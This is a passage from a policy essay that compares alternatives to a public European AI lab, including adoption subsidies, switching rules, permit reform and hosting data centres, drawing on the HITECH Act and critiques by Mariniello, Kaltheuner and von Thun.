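The model for the joint ventures is China's car industry. From 1994 foreign carmakers had to work with a Chinese partner, and the state-owned partners mostly collected profits without learning to design cars. But skilled workers and better parts reached independent Chinese firms, some of which now lead in electric cars. That took decades. One reader of the essay doubted the same approach would work through the public sector, where people change jobs less often.

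There are legal and diplomatic obstacles too. The Irish Times' *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?* (2025) notes that World Trade Organization rules on public purchasing require governments to consider domestic and foreign bidders equally. Washington might also retaliate against a digital tax, since it has already threatened tariffs over the EU's enforcement of existing technology laws.

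### Are organisations the bottleneck?

The strategy assumes that better models would add little because organisations are slow to change how they work. In their essay on who profits from AI, Garicano and Saa-Requejo write that most organisations lack their own data, the authority to redesign jobs and the ability to overcome internal resistance. Their main example is the HITECH Act of 2009, under which the United States spent 27 billion dollars on digitising health records. More than a decade later, they write, doctors spend about half their day on those records and a quarter with patients.

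The programme did achieve what it paid for, which was the adoption of electronic records. The federal government paid hospitals and doctors to use approved software, and later cut payments to those that did not. About 9% of American hospitals had even a basic electronic record system in 2008, and 84% did by 2015. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found in 2017 that adoption rose by about 14 percentage points a year in hospitals that qualified for the incentive payments and by 3 points in those that did not.

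The figures on doctors' time are weaker evidence. They closely match those in a 2016 study that observed 57 doctors and counted time spent on records together with other desk work. Doctors also filled in forms before 2009, so the figures do not measure how much work the software added.

Still, nearly every hospital got the technology and the expected time savings did not follow, which supports the premise. Many hospitals also could not easily exchange records, and Congress did not ban deliberately blocking data until 2016. That is a reason to write rules on switching before paying for adoption. It also counts against the proposed tax relief, which would pay companies to install AI much as HITECH paid hospitals to install software.

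Programming is the best counterexample, because developers handed much of their work to AI agents soon after the models became good enough, with little government help. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reply that coding is a small part of the economy, and they cite the Stanford AI Index 2026, which found very little use of agents in almost every other business function. But adoption may have been slow there either because companies were unready for agents or because the agents were not yet good enough for the work. If the agents were not good enough, access to the best models matters more than the strategy implies.

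According to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, European businesses lag partly because they lack skills and capital, and those that do buy AI get almost all of it from American cloud providers. Wider adoption would therefore make a cut-off from those providers more damaging. In the earlier insurance formula, this raises *L*, the loss to a country with no model of its own.

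Rules on switching would have helped somewhat in June, because other American models stayed on sale. If Washington blocked all of them, users would need open-weight models. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, reports that four of the best five in August were Chinese. The Decoder reports a Chinese proposal to keep the country's most sensitive models within China. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's answer is the shared open model behind the frontier, which also needs public money.

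### Rules instead of nationality

Four months before the June order, Mario Mariniello argued in *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) that a developer's origin matters less than the rules it follows. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank that takes no position of its own, published the paper. Mariniello points out that a European company can also build a biased model or take work that offends European values, citing the French firm Capgemini, which had a contract with the American immigration enforcement agency. He wants the EU to apply its laws equally to everyone and suggests moving enforcement from the Commission to an independent body.

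This would cost little beyond inspectors' salaries, but it would require the Commission to give up some power, and it conflicts with the second-mover plan to deregulate. Another Bruegel commentary finds no convincing evidence that protecting fundamental rights has held back European AI. It notes that in 2003 Europe accounted for 22% of the world's spending on high-tech research and the United States for 55%. The gap therefore long predates the current rules, though they could still slow adoption.

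Mariniello's argument addresses bias well but supply poorly. European regulators can fine a company for how its model behaves, but they cannot make the US government let the company sell it. In June, the US government could give Anthropic orders because it is an American company. Mariniello does accept public investment in enough computing power to keep the economy running during a disruption, and that reserve could run open models. His Bruegel colleagues Alicia García-Herrero and Bertin Martens went further in October, suggesting that Chinese restrictions could show Europe it needs to do more to develop its own AI.

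### Permits, power and capital

Other reforms would make it easier for private companies to build. Poland Insight's *Why Is Europe Losing the AI Race?* puts the typical wait for a European data-centre permit at around 18 months, and up to 48 in complex cases. At its recent pace of doubling every seven months, the computing power of the largest AI site grows over 18 months by a factor of

2^(18 ÷ 7) ≈ 6

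If a company applied to build a site as large as today's leading one, the planned site would have a sixth of the leading site's power by the time the permit arrived, before construction had started.

People who disagree about most of economic policy agree that data centres are hard to build. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, finds that land, water, power and grid connections limit the growth of data centres more than capital does. ICLE, an American think tank that favours free markets, wants faster permits, bigger grids and deeper capital markets. It also wants Europe to stay inside the American-led system of technology controls instead of excluding foreign suppliers. The Centre for Future Generations, which supports a public lab, proposes special zones with simpler permits to attract private money "without large public expenditure". Governments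 can adopt these proposals and still fund a lab.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would speed up permits and improve access to energy and finance, according to the law firm CMS. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the planned expansion of data centres to need 200 billion euros by 2036, mostly from private sources. But capital is scarce in the EU. Its firms attracted 15.8 billion dollars of AI venture capital in 2025, compared with about 194 billion for American firms, according to figures in The Next Web's article.

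These reforms need little public spending, but customers repay most grid investment through their electricity bills. The Commission estimated in 2023 that Europe's grids needed 584 billion euros of investment by 2030. National and local governments would have to do much of the work, often against the wishes of residents who would lose a chance to object. In a cut-off, new data centres would help only if Europeans could keep running them and had a model to run.

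### The Europe 2031 proposal

*Europe 2031* (2026), by Daan Juijn, Alex Petropoulos and colleagues, appeared the day before the June order. In its scenario, which the group says is not a prediction, Europe falls so far behind in AI that by 2031 the United States can demand control of the Dutch company ASML. Petropoulos helped write a 2025 plan for a joint European lab, but the scenario describes Europe as unlikely to catch up in language models. Juijn told Science|Business that Europe should still fund long shots such as world models, so he and his colleagues are not direct opponents of EFAI.

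Some critics want Europe to host so much computing power that others would lose too much by cutting Europe off. American cloud companies would build many of the data centres, under European jurisdiction, and guarantee access to frontier models in return. RAND Europe (2025) earlier recommended a similar policy of "strategic indispensability". Juijn told Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, that if the US government broke the deal, Europe could switch off the electricity to American data centres on its soil.

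Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects the world to have 373 gigawatts of AI computing in 2031. On current plans Europe would host slightly under 5%, or about 17.5 gigawatts, and the target is 15%, or 56. xAI's Memphis campus cost about 38 billion dollars per gigawatt. At that price the difference would cost

(56 − 17.5) × $38 billion ≈ $1.5 trillion

Private companies would pay most of the cost. But if governments had to offer grants and tax breaks worth just 5% of it, they would spend around 73 billion dollars, about twice the cost of CFG's plan.

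### Kaltheuner's criticism

Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, calculates that 55 gigawatts running continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the electricity Germany used in 2024. Since Europe would reach 17.5 gigawatts anyway, the proposal accounts for about 340 of those terawatt-hours, still roughly an eighth of the EU's current use. Chips are also scarce, so Europe would have to outbid places with cheaper power, including the countries meant to be its allies in the scenario. Kaltheuner expects cloud companies to ask for tax breaks, weaker environmental rules and guaranteed electricity.

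In return, Europe would get data centres that mostly run American models, which Kaltheuner likens to building "a quickly depreciating factory for someone else's cars". If models become interchangeable, Europe will have spent heavily on access to something cheap. If the labs sell AI workers that customers cannot easily replace, Europe's whole economy will depend on those labs.

Kaltheuner also thinks the scenario shows its own remedy would fail, because in 2029 the fictional US government rations computing power and halves Europe's allocation. This is not entirely fair, since the Europe in the story never followed the recommendations and had little to bargain with. But the strength of a guarantee depends on how much Washington would lose by breaking it, and cutting electricity to the data centres would also hurt every European hospital and company that relied on them.

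Max von Thun argues that more American data centres would increase Washington's leverage, and that Europe's real strength is its market. According to an analysis he cites, AI companies that could sell only in the United States would need an average of 2,400 dollars a month from each of 70 million American office workers. Juijn had already argued in the Science|Business article that labs short of computing power would have little reason to keep serving Europe. The leading labs currently rent all the chips they can get, which supports Juijn's argument, though a glut of chips would support von Thun's.

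Running the models in Europe would not have exempted European users from the June order, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. Only a threat to shut down the data centres in retaliation could have helped, and few governments would carry it out over a model that had been on sale for three days. *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), The Future Society's review of the arguments for hosting, leaves open whether compute can secure access agreements at all. American firms may also refuse to keep their best models in European data centres that spies could break into.

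### Subsidies by another name

| Alternative | Public cost | Who must act | Effect in a cut-off like June's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax relief for adoption | Possibly over €10 billion a year | Finance ministries and company managers | Larger losses |
| Rules on switching | Small | Commission, European Parliament and member states | Helps while another supplier is available |
| Public bodies as customers | Existing budgets, plus some lost tax | Hospitals, schools, tax offices and armed forces | Helps if their tools work with several models |
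| Equal enforcement of EU law | Small | Commission and member states | None |
| Permits, grids and capital markets | Low for budgets, high for electricity customers | National and local governments | Little |
| Hosting 15% of AI compute | Perhaps tens of billions | European governments, American companies and Washington | No exemption, but a possible threat |

Several of these programmes could fail in the same ways critics expect a public lab to. Tax relief can pay for work that companies would have done anyway. Garicano and Saa-Requejo acknowledge that the joint ventures they propose might survive on public contracts without building any skill. Officials would also have to decide which firms qualified. A government that depended on American data centres for its AI would find it hard to refuse their owners another tax break.

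Adoption programmes have an advantage over a single lab because they can fail in one hospital and succeed in the next. If officials collect the results, they can compare the hospitals and stop paying for what does not work.

How much a lab takes away from these alternatives depends on its size. Each year, CFG's lab would spend seven times Apply AI's whole budget. The main public contribution to EFAI is computing time worth about 250 million euros a year, on machines that governments already own or have ordered. Cancelling EFAI would free that time for other researchers, but governments could not spend it on tax relief or a new power line.
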